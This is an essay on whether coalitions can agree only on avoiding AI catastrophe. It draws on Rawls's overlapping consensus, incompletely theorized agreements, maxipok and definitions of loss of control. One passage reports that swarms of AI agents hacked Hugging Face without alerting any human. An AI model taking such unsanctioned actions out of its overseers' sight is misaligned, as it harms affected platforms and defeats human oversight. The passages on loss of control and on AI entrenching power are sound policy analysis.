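# Agreeing only on avoiding catastrophe as the basis for broad AI coalitions

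## What it means to agree only on avoiding catastrophe

In a catastrophe-only agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), parties who want different things from the technology agree that advanced AI must not cause a catastrophe, and leave every other question about AI open. The parties may be states, companies, researchers or campaigners, and the agreement may be a treaty, a signed statement or a loose political alliance. Advanced AI means, roughly, systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Several large companies hope to go further and build superintelligence, which the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes as AI far beyond the best humans in every domain.

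Such an agreement became a political issue in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. The heads of two competitors, OpenAI and xAI, said they agreed with him, but President Trump rejected the idea. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* described left-wing and right-wing populists who agree on little except that someone should rein in AI.

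### Thin and thick goals

A success criterion is a standard for judging whether the transition to advanced AI went well. A thin goal is a success criterion whose only condition is that catastrophe is avoided. Convergence Analysis' *AI governance needs a theory of victory* sets a thin goal of "existential security", a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible. By that standard, a world in this state has succeeded regardless of who owns its AI systems and how the owners share the gains.

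A thick goal adds conditions about power, benefits or rights. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, recommends working towards institutions in which no single country or company dominates advanced AI. Anyone who counts such institutions as part of success, alongside survival, has a thick goal.

Shared goals can be thicker or thinner, depending on how much people have to agree on. In the *Viatopia* essay, MacAskill wants society to reach a position from which it can steer towards a very good future, without deciding now what that future is. His provisional list of conditions includes very low catastrophic risk, material abundance, the ability to avoid war, and public deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. This is a humbler aim than utopia, as he says, but it requires much more than survival, and a government that wanted to control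 public deliberation could not honestly agree to it.

Residual choices are the decisions that a shared goal does not settle, such as who controls advanced AI and who gains from it. The less the goal specifies, the more of these choices remain. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a small example from a September 2026 conference in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, jointly called for significant restrictions on AI development, with government oversight and corporate accountability. But Sanders wants a treaty with China to prevent an arms race, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI technology altogether. Their alliance does not settle how to deal with China, and someone would have to decide that if it ever won power.

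### Four parties and what they want

Any broad coalition would need safety advocates, national governments, AI ethicists and the AI industry. The members of each group disagree among themselves, and some people belong to more than one group. Amodei, for example, is both an AI chief executive and a prominent advocate of caution.

Safety advocates would have to change their priorities least, because avoiding catastrophe is already their first goal. Texas Public Radio describes their main fear as a catastrophic outcome such as autonomous machines killing off humanity. Many of them want more than survival, though. Effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds much safety research, generally aim to maximize humanity's long-term welfare, and *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that a future in which people survive could still fall far short of what is possible. Policy researchers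 in this camp also worry about what people will do, not just machines. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* (Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues) names three severe risks: takeover by misaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human ones), wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power in a small group.

Governments want growth, security and standing for their own countries. Ministers set out some of these aims in forewords to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The British minister looks forward to AI that brings security, opportunity and growth. The Indian minister ties safety to inclusion and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. Texas Public Radio reports that a US Defense Department post promised the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". American dominance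 and fair access for India are hard to reconcile in one document, but an agreement only to avoid catastrophe doesn't have to reconcile them. Both governments also have a positive reason to sign. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers across the world agree, holds that AI risks are global and that coalitions often handle them better than single countries or companies can.

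AI ethicists are the hardest to recruit. They work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring systems, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the growing power of technology companies, and some of them think that talk of extinction distracts from these harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should mean preventing or reducing any harm from AI. They also point out that how people define a field affects who counts as an expert in it and whom politicians consult. An ethicist could therefore agree fully with a catastrophe-only statement and still lose by signing it, if her signature helped to confirm that her own subject is secondary.

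She might still sign. The ethicists are also concerned about autonomous weapons, and a rule that forces companies to disclose what their systems do could serve her purposes even if it was written for other reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed that scholars of near-term and long-term concerns work together on selected policies in this way, while keeping their separate reasons. The paper took the model from law, where it is called an incompletely theorized agreement. It is related to what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

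Industry's motives are the most mixed, and a chief executive's signature could reflect any of them. Companies want revenue, market share and room to build, and a goal limited to avoiding catastrophe affects none of these directly. Their leaders also say they are alarmed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. According to Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investors who oppose regulation accuse the people who warn of doom of fronting for companies that want to use regulation to crush rivals. Companies also have a commercial reason to support the goal. The *Singapore Consensus* cites business polling in which worries about safety and risk are a leading obstacle to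 AI adoption.

AI experts do seem to share some common ground. In a survey of them, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks, and agreement was high among safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. But this shared concern is much less than a shared goal, and respondents may have had quite different events in mind when they answered about "catastrophic" risks.

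### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" has at least five meanings in this debate. The simplest is extinction, the meaning used in the statement that hundreds of prominent figures signed in 2023.

Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People need not die for this to happen. MacAskill and Assadi give two examples: a misaligned superintelligence that takes over and keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as humans conserve giant pandas, and a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes. The loss must be permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as an "endurable" risk, extremely horrible but not existential,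 because humanity could eventually recover. The loss must also be drastic, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok* interprets as making the future roughly as bad as extinction would.

Even specialists find this definition hard to make precise. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether to judge a catastrophe by how events turn out or by the prospects at the time. Suppose a junta seizes the world's AI systems and has an even chance of ruling forever. If we judge by prospects, the catastrophe has already happened on the day of the coup, but if we judge by how events turn out, nobody can tell yet whether it has.

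Definitions of loss of control over AI systems differ on how severe and how lasting the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official ones. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which might be temporary. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the literature and found no agreed meaning. They rated twelve published scenarios by severity and persistence, and sorted them into "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, hard but possible to contain) and "strict" loss of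 control (maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction).

The same paper quotes a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal whose definition of loss of control includes an AI system merely operating beyond the scope its designers intended. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, without alerting any human. That appears to meet the senators' definition, but it would meet the one in the *International AI Safety Report* only if nobody had a clear way to regain control.

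Legislators often define catastrophe by mass-casualty events, which are easier to count. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a guide to the act by the law firm Goodwin, adds that the harm must come from a single incident, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

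The last meaning is permanent rule by a small group with the help of AI. Bostrom's definition already includes the worst versions of it. Others list it separately, as Delaney and colleagues do under concentration of power. A separate entry can also cover rule that isn't permanent.

How thin the goal is depends on which of these meanings a coalition adopts. Suppose one company comes to control the most capable AI systems, which obey it perfectly. Nobody dies, but after a few years no government or rival can overrule the company. This is not extinction, and it is not loss of control in the official senses, because the company firmly controls the systems. The Californian definition does not apply, because no single incident has killed 50 people or destroyed a billion dollars' worth of property. Under Bostrom's definition, the situation would be an existential catastrophe if it turned out to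 be permanent and sufficiently bad, but not if it lasted only ten years. A coalition that had listed AI-enabled concentration of power as a catastrophe could object at once.

A coalition that adopts Bostrom's definition therefore takes a position on power, whether or not its members realize it. It condemns permanent tyranny but takes no view on dominance that is long and reversible, or permanent and mild. The four parties would be most likely to disagree about these cases.

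The example also shows that the number of events a definition covers is a poor guide to how thin it is. California's threshold of 50 casualties covers far more accidents than "extinction" does, yet it involves fewer judgments about who should rule than Bostrom's definition.

### A rule for one person and a goal for many

The best-known thin criterion is Bostrom's "maxipok" rule. As a rule of thumb, someone who wants to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the notation of *Beyond Existential Risk*, *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person takes a given action, and *K* is the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe occurs. Maxipok ranks actions by *P* alone, so an action that yields a *P* of 91% and leaves AI in one company's hands ranks above one that yields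 90% and spreads control widely. MacAskill and Assadi reject the rule because they think *K* can vary a great deal.

Maxipok is advice to a single decision-maker, based on the belief that the difference between catastrophe and survival matters far more than the differences among the futures in which people survive. Members of a coalition that agrees only on avoiding catastrophe don't need to share that belief. They may care intensely about who governs the surviving world, but leave the question out of their agreement because they know they would never settle it. MacAskill could therefore reject maxipok and still sign such an agreement because a more extensive one would attract too few signatories. Someone who firmly believes in maxipok could also refuse to sign, if she thought the coalition would make catastrophe more likely.

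Maxipok also demands more than the shared goal of avoiding catastrophe. It is a rule for maximizing, so a further tenth of a percentage point of safety outranks any other good. The members of a coalition can instead treat avoiding catastrophe as a limit on what anyone may do, and otherwise compete as hard as they like. An objection to maxipok may therefore not apply to the shared goal, and each needs its own defense.

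### Two claims about thin goals

Supporters of a goal limited to avoiding catastrophe claim that more parties will join, and will do more together, than if the goal also settled how to share power and benefits. Critics claim that such a goal leaves those choices to whoever is already powerful, because somebody has to make them and the agreement gives everyone else no say. Both could be right, since a treaty might bring in every government and still leave three companies to decide who gains from AI.

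Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim about cooperation. Philosophers have worked out when people with different reasons can keep to a common rule, and whether they would still keep it after one of them grew stronger. Comparing AI declarations can show whether thinner texts attract more signatures, and surveys and experiments can show which goals people accept when they have a choice. Signatures measure only how many parties joined. Older treaties against a shared danger, and the conduct of AI companies and governments since they signed, are better guides to whether parties change what they do after signing.

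Bargaining theory and the economic theory of contracts, which deal with who decides whatever an agreement does not cover, are the most exact tools for assessing the claim about power. Political philosophy and history are also relevant. All of this evidence needs a comparison, because the companies that own the most capable AI systems already make many of these decisions, with or without an agreement. Critics therefore have to show that a thin agreement left the weaker parties worse off than they would have been with no agreement, or with a thicker one that the powerful would have signed, and not just that powerful parties were in charge afterward.

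## Philosophical arguments for agreement without shared reasons

People often follow the same rule for contradictory reasons. A Catholic may oppose torture because God made human beings in his image, and an atheist because suffering is bad, but they can agree to outlaw it without either converting the other. Several philosophers have worked out what makes such agreements possible and what makes them last, mostly in writing about constitutions and human rights. Writers on AI have borrowed their ideas to argue that people who disagree about nearly everything can still cooperate to prevent a catastrophe.

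The philosophers mainly defended agreeing on a rule while leaving the reasons for it open. A catastrophe-only agreement also leaves open the choices that remain once catastrophe is avoided, including who holds power. The philosophers' arguments do not automatically justify leaving the question of power open.

### Rawls's three kinds of agreement

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), John Rawls began by observing that free people never stop disagreeing about religion, morality and what makes life worth living. He called this the fact of pluralism, and thought a government could make everyone share a single doctrine only by oppression. So he looked for something narrower that they could share, which he called a political conception of justice. This is a set of moral principles for a society's main political, social and economic institutions that doesn't depend on any one religion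 or philosophy.

An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing doctrines endorse the same political conception of justice, each from within their own doctrine. In Rawls's model case, a religious believer supports the basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill derives them from a general theory of autonomy or individuality. A third citizen has no complete theory of life, and supports them because he thinks the values of fair political cooperation normally outweigh any values that conflict with them. Rawls compared the shared principles to theorems that people can reach from different premises.

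Rawls expected any workable conception of justice to be broadly liberal, meaning that it would specify basic rights and opportunities, give them priority over the general welfare, and assure everyone of enough material means to use them. People in an overlapping consensus have therefore already settled many of the choices that a catastrophe-only agreement leaves open. They have also agreed on how to argue and assess evidence. Rawls considered an agreement on principles worthless without this, because nobody could tell whether an institution satisfied the principles. He proposed that citizens rely on common sense and uncontroversial science.

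He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, or truce. His typical example is a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Prudent negotiators draft it so that both states know neither would gain by breaking it. Each then complies out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for honoring treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

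An edict of toleration might have the same wording in both cases. To tell them apart, Rawls asked what a party would do if it came to dominate the others. His believer and his Kantian would still support everyone's liberties, because their own doctrines require it. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would not have, because both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Toleration between them could last only while neither side was able to win.

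In *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005), first published in 1993, Rawls placed a "constitutional consensus" between the truce and the overlapping consensus. Citizens at this stage accept democratic procedures, such as elections, voting rights and freedom of political speech, as settled principles. They don't yet share a deeper idea of society or citizenship that would justify those procedures, and they haven't agreed on how to distribute wealth and opportunity. Rawls expected ordinary politics to move them toward an overlapping consensus, because a party that wants a majority has to persuade people outside its own group with arguments they can accept.

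Rawls also limited entry to reasonable doctrines, which must accept constitutional democracy. He thought many religions could do this without becoming liberal themselves, and in a 1998 letter he named Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam. But he wrote that political liberalism does not engage people who see politics as a struggle between friend and foe. A global AI agreement can't be so selective, because it would be of little use without China's government, which rejects constitutional democracy as Rawls understood it. In 1987 Rawls hoped to extend his theory to relations between states later. He said only that he would look for principles to regulate a confederation, because he agreed with Kant that a world state would be either an oppressive autocracy or a scene of constant civil war.

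### Settling particulars and leaving theory open

Courts decide cases with much less agreement than Rawls wanted. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that participants in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges may disagree about why free speech matters, for example, and still agree to release a demonstrator because the police would not have arrested someone with the opposite message. Sunstein saw this practice as a source of social stability and a way for people who disagree to show each other respect.

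Rawls and Sunstein both let people agree for their own reasons, but Rawls wanted them to agree on general principles that would cover all the main institutions and last for generations. Sunstein's judges agree on how to decide the case in front of them, and may never find out what principle, if any, unites their decisions. Agreement on a single case is easier to reach, but it gives less guidance about the next one.

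In a later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein distinguished incompletely theorized agreements on abstract formulations, such as "equality under the law", from those on particular doctrines and practices. People need abstract agreements to write a constitution and particular ones to live under it. "Advanced AI must not cause a catastrophe" is an abstract formulation. Two people can sign it and still disagree about whether a company should release a certain model. Requiring companies to let outside inspectors test their largest models before release would be a particular practice, and people could agree on it without sharing a definition of catastrophe.

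Anyone who cites Sunstein in favor of a catastrophe-only goal therefore has to say whether they mean agreement on specific rules or on an abstract goal. That courts can decide cases without a theory is evidence that people can agree on specific rules. It is much weaker evidence that an abstract goal will guide the conduct of the people who share it. A coalition built on such a goal may turn out to be what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a conflationary alliance, whose members mean different things by the goal they share.

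### The rights on which everyone agreed

A famous example of agreement without shared reasons is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. While a UN commission drafted the text, UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, asked philosophers and other thinkers what such rights could rest on. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part, later described a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed on condition that no one asked them why. Maritain still thought the reasons mattered. He was certain that his own were the only true ones, but he accepted that others could be just as certain of theirs and still support the same practical rules.

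In a 1990s essay, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asked what an "unforced consensus" on human rights would require. He had in mind something like Rawls's overlapping consensus, but between civilizations. Taylor separated a norm, such as a ban on torture, from the theory that justifies it and from the legal form that protects it. Western law usually protects people by giving each individual rights they can claim in court. Taylor pointed out that Buddhist reformers in Thailand could defend similar protections on the basis of non-violence, without the Western picture of the individual. He expected agreement on norms to come first, but thought it would stay fragile unless the parties then came to understand one another's reasons, because they would eventually have to revise or extend what they had agreed.

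The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has thirty articles, which include rights to vote, to social security, to education and to an adequate standard of living. Forty-eight states voted for it and none against, while six communist members, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. So governments with incompatible philosophies endorsed a long text with substantial provisions on power and benefits. This shows that people who can't agree on reasons can still agree on more than a bare minimum.

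The Declaration achieved this success at the expense of legal force, since it bound no state. When the United Nations turned the Declaration into treaties, it put civil and political rights in one covenant and economic and social rights in another, so that a state could join either without the other. The United States has ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the covenant on economic and social rights. Both found it easier to accept a thick text than to take on thick obligations. Supporters of thin AI agreements can fairly reply that they care about binding agreements, for which the covenants are a better precedent than the Declaration.

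### Uses of these ideas in AI policy

Stix and Maas, who want researchers on near-term and long-term harms to cooperate, set two conditions for an incompletely theorized agreement. The disagreement must be hard to resolve, either because nobody can settle it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through, and both sides must want to address the same urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas feared that a divided field would lose its influence over policymakers, as they think nanotechnology researchers did after two of their most prominent figures, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, feuded publicly in 2003.

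A catastrophe-only agreement plausibly meets the first condition, since people won't soon agree on what humanity's long-term aim should be, or on how likely superintelligence is to kill anyone. The urgency condition is harder to meet. Stix and Maas admit that anyone who proposes such an agreement has already judged AI's problems urgent, and that others may contest this. An ethicist who thinks superintelligence is distant, for example, may think it urgent to regulate facial recognition but not to sign a treaty about extinction.

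Stix and Maas propose that people who worry about the present and people who worry about the distant future work together on norms for publishing risky research, rules for military AI, protections against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on tools that let authorities covertly shape what citizens see and think. The first camp wants limits on these tools because it distrusts surveillance companies and the governments that use their products, while the second fears that one generation might use them to impose its values on all later ones. A coalition that adopted this policy would restrict what powerful people may do, a goal that goes beyond survival. Stix and Maas found the policy by asking what both camps already wanted, and someone who asked only for the least that both could tolerate might have missed it.

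They also describe three ways in which such agreements go wrong:

- The agreement may be brittle. Since the parties never examined their underlying disagreement, they don't know which new question will break the agreement.
- It may stop people from talking too soon. Two groups that quickly settle on policy X might both have come to prefer policy Y if they had continued to argue.
- The parties may agree only on a vague principle. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme with specified safety tests, which somebody can carry out, with the principle that developers should ensure responsible AI development. They call the vague sort of agreement the worst of both worlds, because people stop debating their principles and get no policy in return.

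"Advanced AI must not cause a catastrophe" is much closer to the vague principle than to the certification scheme. A coalition that agrees on nothing more specific does what Stix and Maas warn against.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) which values developers should build into AI systems. He distinguished a minimalist approach, which ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which aims at the best values for a whole society or the world. He considered minimalism a sound starting point, but noted that AI could be safe and reliable and still be far from what people want. He also advised against searching for the true moral theory, because even if developers found it, they couldn't convince everyone else and would end up imposing it.

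Gabriel looked instead for principles that could win a global overlapping consensus, and thought human rights had much to recommend them. But negative rights, such as the right not to be killed, have wide support and give little guidance on what AI should be for, while positive rights, such as rights to health care or education, give more guidance but have much less support. A coalition faces much the same trade-off between support and guidance when it chooses between a thin and a thick goal.

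Gabriel concluded that it might be premature to talk of an overlapping consensus. A review of 84 sets of AI principles by Jobin and colleagues had found convergence on five themes: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. But people who agree that AI should be "fair" may mean only that its procedures should be unbiased, or they may also care about who gains and loses from it. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and whole regions, including Africa and Central Asia, were underrepresented. Gabriel wanted principles that were concrete, that came from many cultures, and that people still endorsed after seeing them in practice.

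Gabriel also used Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. He thought they would probably start with safety and reducing the risk of accidents and misuse. More tentatively, he suggested that they would want humans to keep some control, and that they might oppose large gaps between the people who benefit from AI and those who lose out. People who don't know which group they will be in have reason to care about that gap. This reasoning suggests that a fair agreement would probably cover more than safety, although safety is the easiest part to be sure of.

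*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes a more precise version of the minimalist option, in which civilian AI systems must not violate negative rights such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. These rights limit how a system may pursue any goal. States would list them in a convention, and a system's behavior would comply if the body that interprets the convention would judge it compliant. Developers would train their systems to predict that body's judgments. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect wide agreement because no government, even an authoritarian one, wants dangerous AI violating rights in its streets.

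Bajgar and Horenovsky cite Sunstein and Rawls together, and treat the overlap between different countries' legal protections as an overlapping consensus. But Rawls required more than overlap, and agreement out of self-interest doesn't qualify. A dictator might accept the convention to keep his monopoly on violence, and may well drop it once the machines obey him reliably. The adjudicating body is more useful for a broad coalition, because parties who agree on who will decide what counts as harm don't need to agree on the answer in advance. A coalition against catastrophe could define "catastrophe" the same way, although its members would then have to agree on who appoints the judges, which is a question about power.

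Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, whose 2020 paper Bajgar and Horenovsky cite, made a similar case about cooperation between East Asia and the West. They argued that mistrust between the two owes more to misunderstandings, and less to fundamental disagreements, than people usually suppose, and that governments can often agree on practical matters even when they disagree on abstract values. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues are right about the misunderstandings, diplomats who draft a minimal text to avoid a clash of values may be leaving out more than they need to.

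### Packaging nothing else with survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who want an international ban on superintelligence, make a more practical argument for a narrow goal. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the suggestion that they should also oppose AI art and robotic weapons in order to have a simpler "anti-AI" message. They want people with every opinion about AI art, drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools to help stop superintelligence, and they predict that the coalition won't survive if its members must first agree on a long list of other questions. They encourage people to work on those other causes separately. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when East and West cooperated to prevent nuclear war even though each still saw the other as a terrible threat.

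The worry is reasonable. Suppose that on each of five extra issues, 70% of the people who oppose superintelligence share the campaign's position, and that their opinions on the five are independent. Then only about 17% of them agree with all five positions. The actual loss would be smaller, because opinions are correlated and people often join a campaign without agreeing with all of its demands, but it would still tend to grow with the number of demands.

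Extra issues can also attract people, though the calculation assumes they only drive people away. An ethicist who would never sign a statement about extinction might join a campaign that also demanded limits on surveillance, and a trade union might join one that also protected jobs. Yudkowsky and Soares's advice works best for people who already regard superintelligence as the overriding danger, and it does little to recruit those who don't. Whether adding issues gains or loses members overall is an empirical question that philosophical argument alone can't settle.

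People can also share their goal without accepting their demand. They say that everyone who doesn't want humanity to go extinct can cooperate to stop the race to superintelligence. But an AI executive may dread extinction and believe that the safest course is for a careful company to build superintelligence first. He rejects the ban because he disagrees about the facts. Rawls foresaw this problem when he said that people need to agree on how to assess evidence as well as on principles.

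A ban on superintelligence has the advantage of being a definite policy, as Stix and Maas recommend. One person can support it because she fears extinction, another because he fears for his job, and a third because she thinks it blasphemous to build a mind greater than a human's. All three will know whether somebody has broken it. However, the companies most eager to build superintelligence are unlikely to join, so the coalition would probably have to do without much of the AI industry.

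### Consensus or truce

A catastrophe-only pact is not an overlapping consensus in Rawls's full sense, because its members agree only on one outcome to avoid, while he was writing about a conception of justice for a society's basic institutions. How they chose their goal is also suspect by his standards. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989), Rawls answered critics who suspected that his idea was "political" in the wrong way, as it would be if philosophers tailored their principles to what existing interests would accept. Supporters of such a limited goal for AI openly recommend it on the ground that nearly everyone would accept it.

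The pact is closer to the approach of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. As Rawls tells it, Hobbes lived among warring sects and classes, and appealed to people's fear of death because he saw no other common basis for political argument. Rawls thought modern democracies could do better because their citizens had inherited three centuries of democratic thought and practice. The American and Chinese governments don't share that inheritance, so fear of death may be the only common basis they have.

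An agreement only to avoid catastrophe may also be firmer than Rawls's theory suggests. Sixteenth-century Catholics who gained the upper hand could get something they wanted by suppressing Protestants, but a country that gains a commanding lead in AI gets nothing it wants from a misaligned superintelligence that kills everyone, including its own people. Its interest in avoiding extinction is as strong after it takes the lead as before. The shared goal of avoiding extinction can therefore pass Rawls's test, which is whether an agreement survives a shift in power, on self-interest alone. Rawls did not think a truce could do this.

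The goal doesn't pass so easily if catastrophe includes permanent rule by a small group. That would be a catastrophe for everyone outside the group, so a party that expects to rule has a strong reason to abandon this part of the agreement once it pulls ahead. This situation closely parallels the wars of religion.

The rules that would put the goal into practice also do poorly on the test. If two countries agreed to pause the training of their most powerful systems, each would comply while they were evenly matched, because a breach would start a race that it might lose. But if one country then got far ahead and its leaders became convinced that their own systems were safe, they could resume training and still sincerely claim to oppose catastrophe as much as ever. The pause would then collapse even though both countries still shared the goal.

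Parties with moral reasons for an agreement may abandon it too. Rawls doubted that utilitarians could belong to an overlapping consensus, because they might have to restrict some people's liberties whenever doing so would maximize total welfare. A believer in maxipok, who ranks actions only by the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, presents a similar difficulty. She would abandon the pause if she calculated that doing so made survival slightly more likely. The other parties therefore can't rely on her to keep the rule, even though her reasons are entirely moral and she is fully committed to the goal.

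For the pact to be more than a truce, its members would need a rule specific enough that they could tell when someone had broken it, and moral reasons to keep it even when they could profit by breaking it. One such reason might be the principle that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent. A Kantian can accept this principle out of respect for persons, and a religious believer can accept it because those lives belong to God. It also applies to a country that leads in AI and thinks the odds are in its favor. The members would also need a common method for judging which systems are dangerous, or the leading country would certify its own systems as safe.

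Even then they would have a consensus about only a single prohibition. Rawls thought that a constitutional regime takes some matters off the political agenda for good, such as whether to permit slavery. Whether to build something that might kill everyone could conceivably join them, but he put the use of nuclear weapons among the questions that people cannot remove from politics, which gives some reason for doubt. His constitutional consensus may be a more realistic model. States might come to treat inspections and procedures for settling disputes as fixed without sharing a theory that justified them or agreeing on how to divide the benefits of AI.

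The best defense of the thin pact is that a truce could be enough, and that truces can grow into something better. Irene Vanini's dissertation *Pluralism as It Is, Pluralism as It Should Be* defends modus vivendi as an alternative to Rawls's approach. Rawls himself explained how a truce might develop. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war, and over generations many came to believe in it. He thought this was possible because most people hold their doctrines rather loosely and never work out all that follows from them. They come to appreciate what the institutions they live under do for them, and when they notice a conflict with their religion or philosophy, they may well revise the doctrine. Trust also grows as each side sees the other keep its word. Rawls remarked that it is hard to believe in the damnation of people with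 whom we have long cooperated on fair terms. If AI agreements could develop like this, it would make sense to bring everyone in now, on whatever terms they will accept, and let their reasons improve later.

This is a serious argument, but the comparison with toleration is imperfect. Toleration had centuries to develop, and when it failed and war followed, people could try again afterward. A coalition against AI catastrophe may have only a few years, and there will be no second attempt if it fails completely.

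The growth that Rawls described also depended on what people received from the arrangement. He allowed that institutions win some loyalty by securing the basic protections any society needs to survive, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the minimum content of natural law. But he expected deeper loyalty to come from secure rights, public reasoning that everyone could follow, and the habit of compromise. A catastrophe-only pact offers its members none of these directly. If it works, the catastrophe doesn't happen, and people may find it hard to grow attached to a treaty whose success they can't see.

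Finally, one of the background conditions in Rawls's account is that no group has enough control of the state to end the truce by imposing its own doctrine on everyone else. Because none did, the rival faiths had to live together long enough to change their minds. Advanced AI could give one government or company that control. Supporters of a thin goal who count on a truce maturing into a consensus therefore need at least one agreement about power, namely that no member may become strong enough to do without the others.

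## Philosophical arguments that a catastrophe-only goal leaves power unchecked

A company or government could keep a promise to avoid catastrophe and still end up ruling everyone else. Critics give four main arguments that a catastrophe-only goal does too little to prevent this. They say that survival is only a small part of what is at stake, that the goal lets whoever builds AI decide for everyone what is safe, that unaccountable power is what causes the danger, and that coalition members may have agreed on a word without agreeing on what it means.

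### Survival as a small part of what is at stake

MacAskill and Assadi argue against maxipok on the premises that the futures in which humanity survives differ greatly in how good they are, and that people's actions this century can permanently affect which of these futures occurs. Since maxipok considers only the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, it will sometimes favor an action that makes the future worse overall.

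Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives an example. Suppose terrorists might wipe out humanity with bioweapons, and the world's governments could respond by merging into a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilization 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, the governments should merge. But if a future in which humanity survives without the merger is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the merger and 95 with it. The merger would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

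A defender of maxipok can reject the first premise by arguing that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, so only the chance of landing in the good group matters. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy and consider three reasons for it. Any society competent enough to survive might be drawn toward the best way of living. There might be a low limit to how good things can get, which would make a near-best future easy to reach. Or the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that a future is close to the best if people adopt it and close to worthless if they don't.

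None of these reasons persuades them. An immortal dictator might never discover what is morally valuable, or might discover it and not care. A limit on how good the future can be would not limit how bad it can be, so the value of surviving futures could still vary enormously. The third reason could be right, but different groups will probably divide the resources of the future among themselves, and only some of them will use their share well. The future would be better if those groups held 30% of the resources than if they held 10%, so value would still vary by degrees.

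The second premise matters because a bad government that collapsed after a century might make little difference in the very long run. MacAskill and Assadi think AI could make institutions permanent for the first time. Engineers can copy a digital agent exactly, keep backups and check that its goals haven't changed, so a superintelligent system might enforce a constitution indefinitely. Temporary power, such as the ten-year Reich that Bostrom called endurable, could also become permanent. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and in that time acquire artificial general intelligence, which could entrench him forever.

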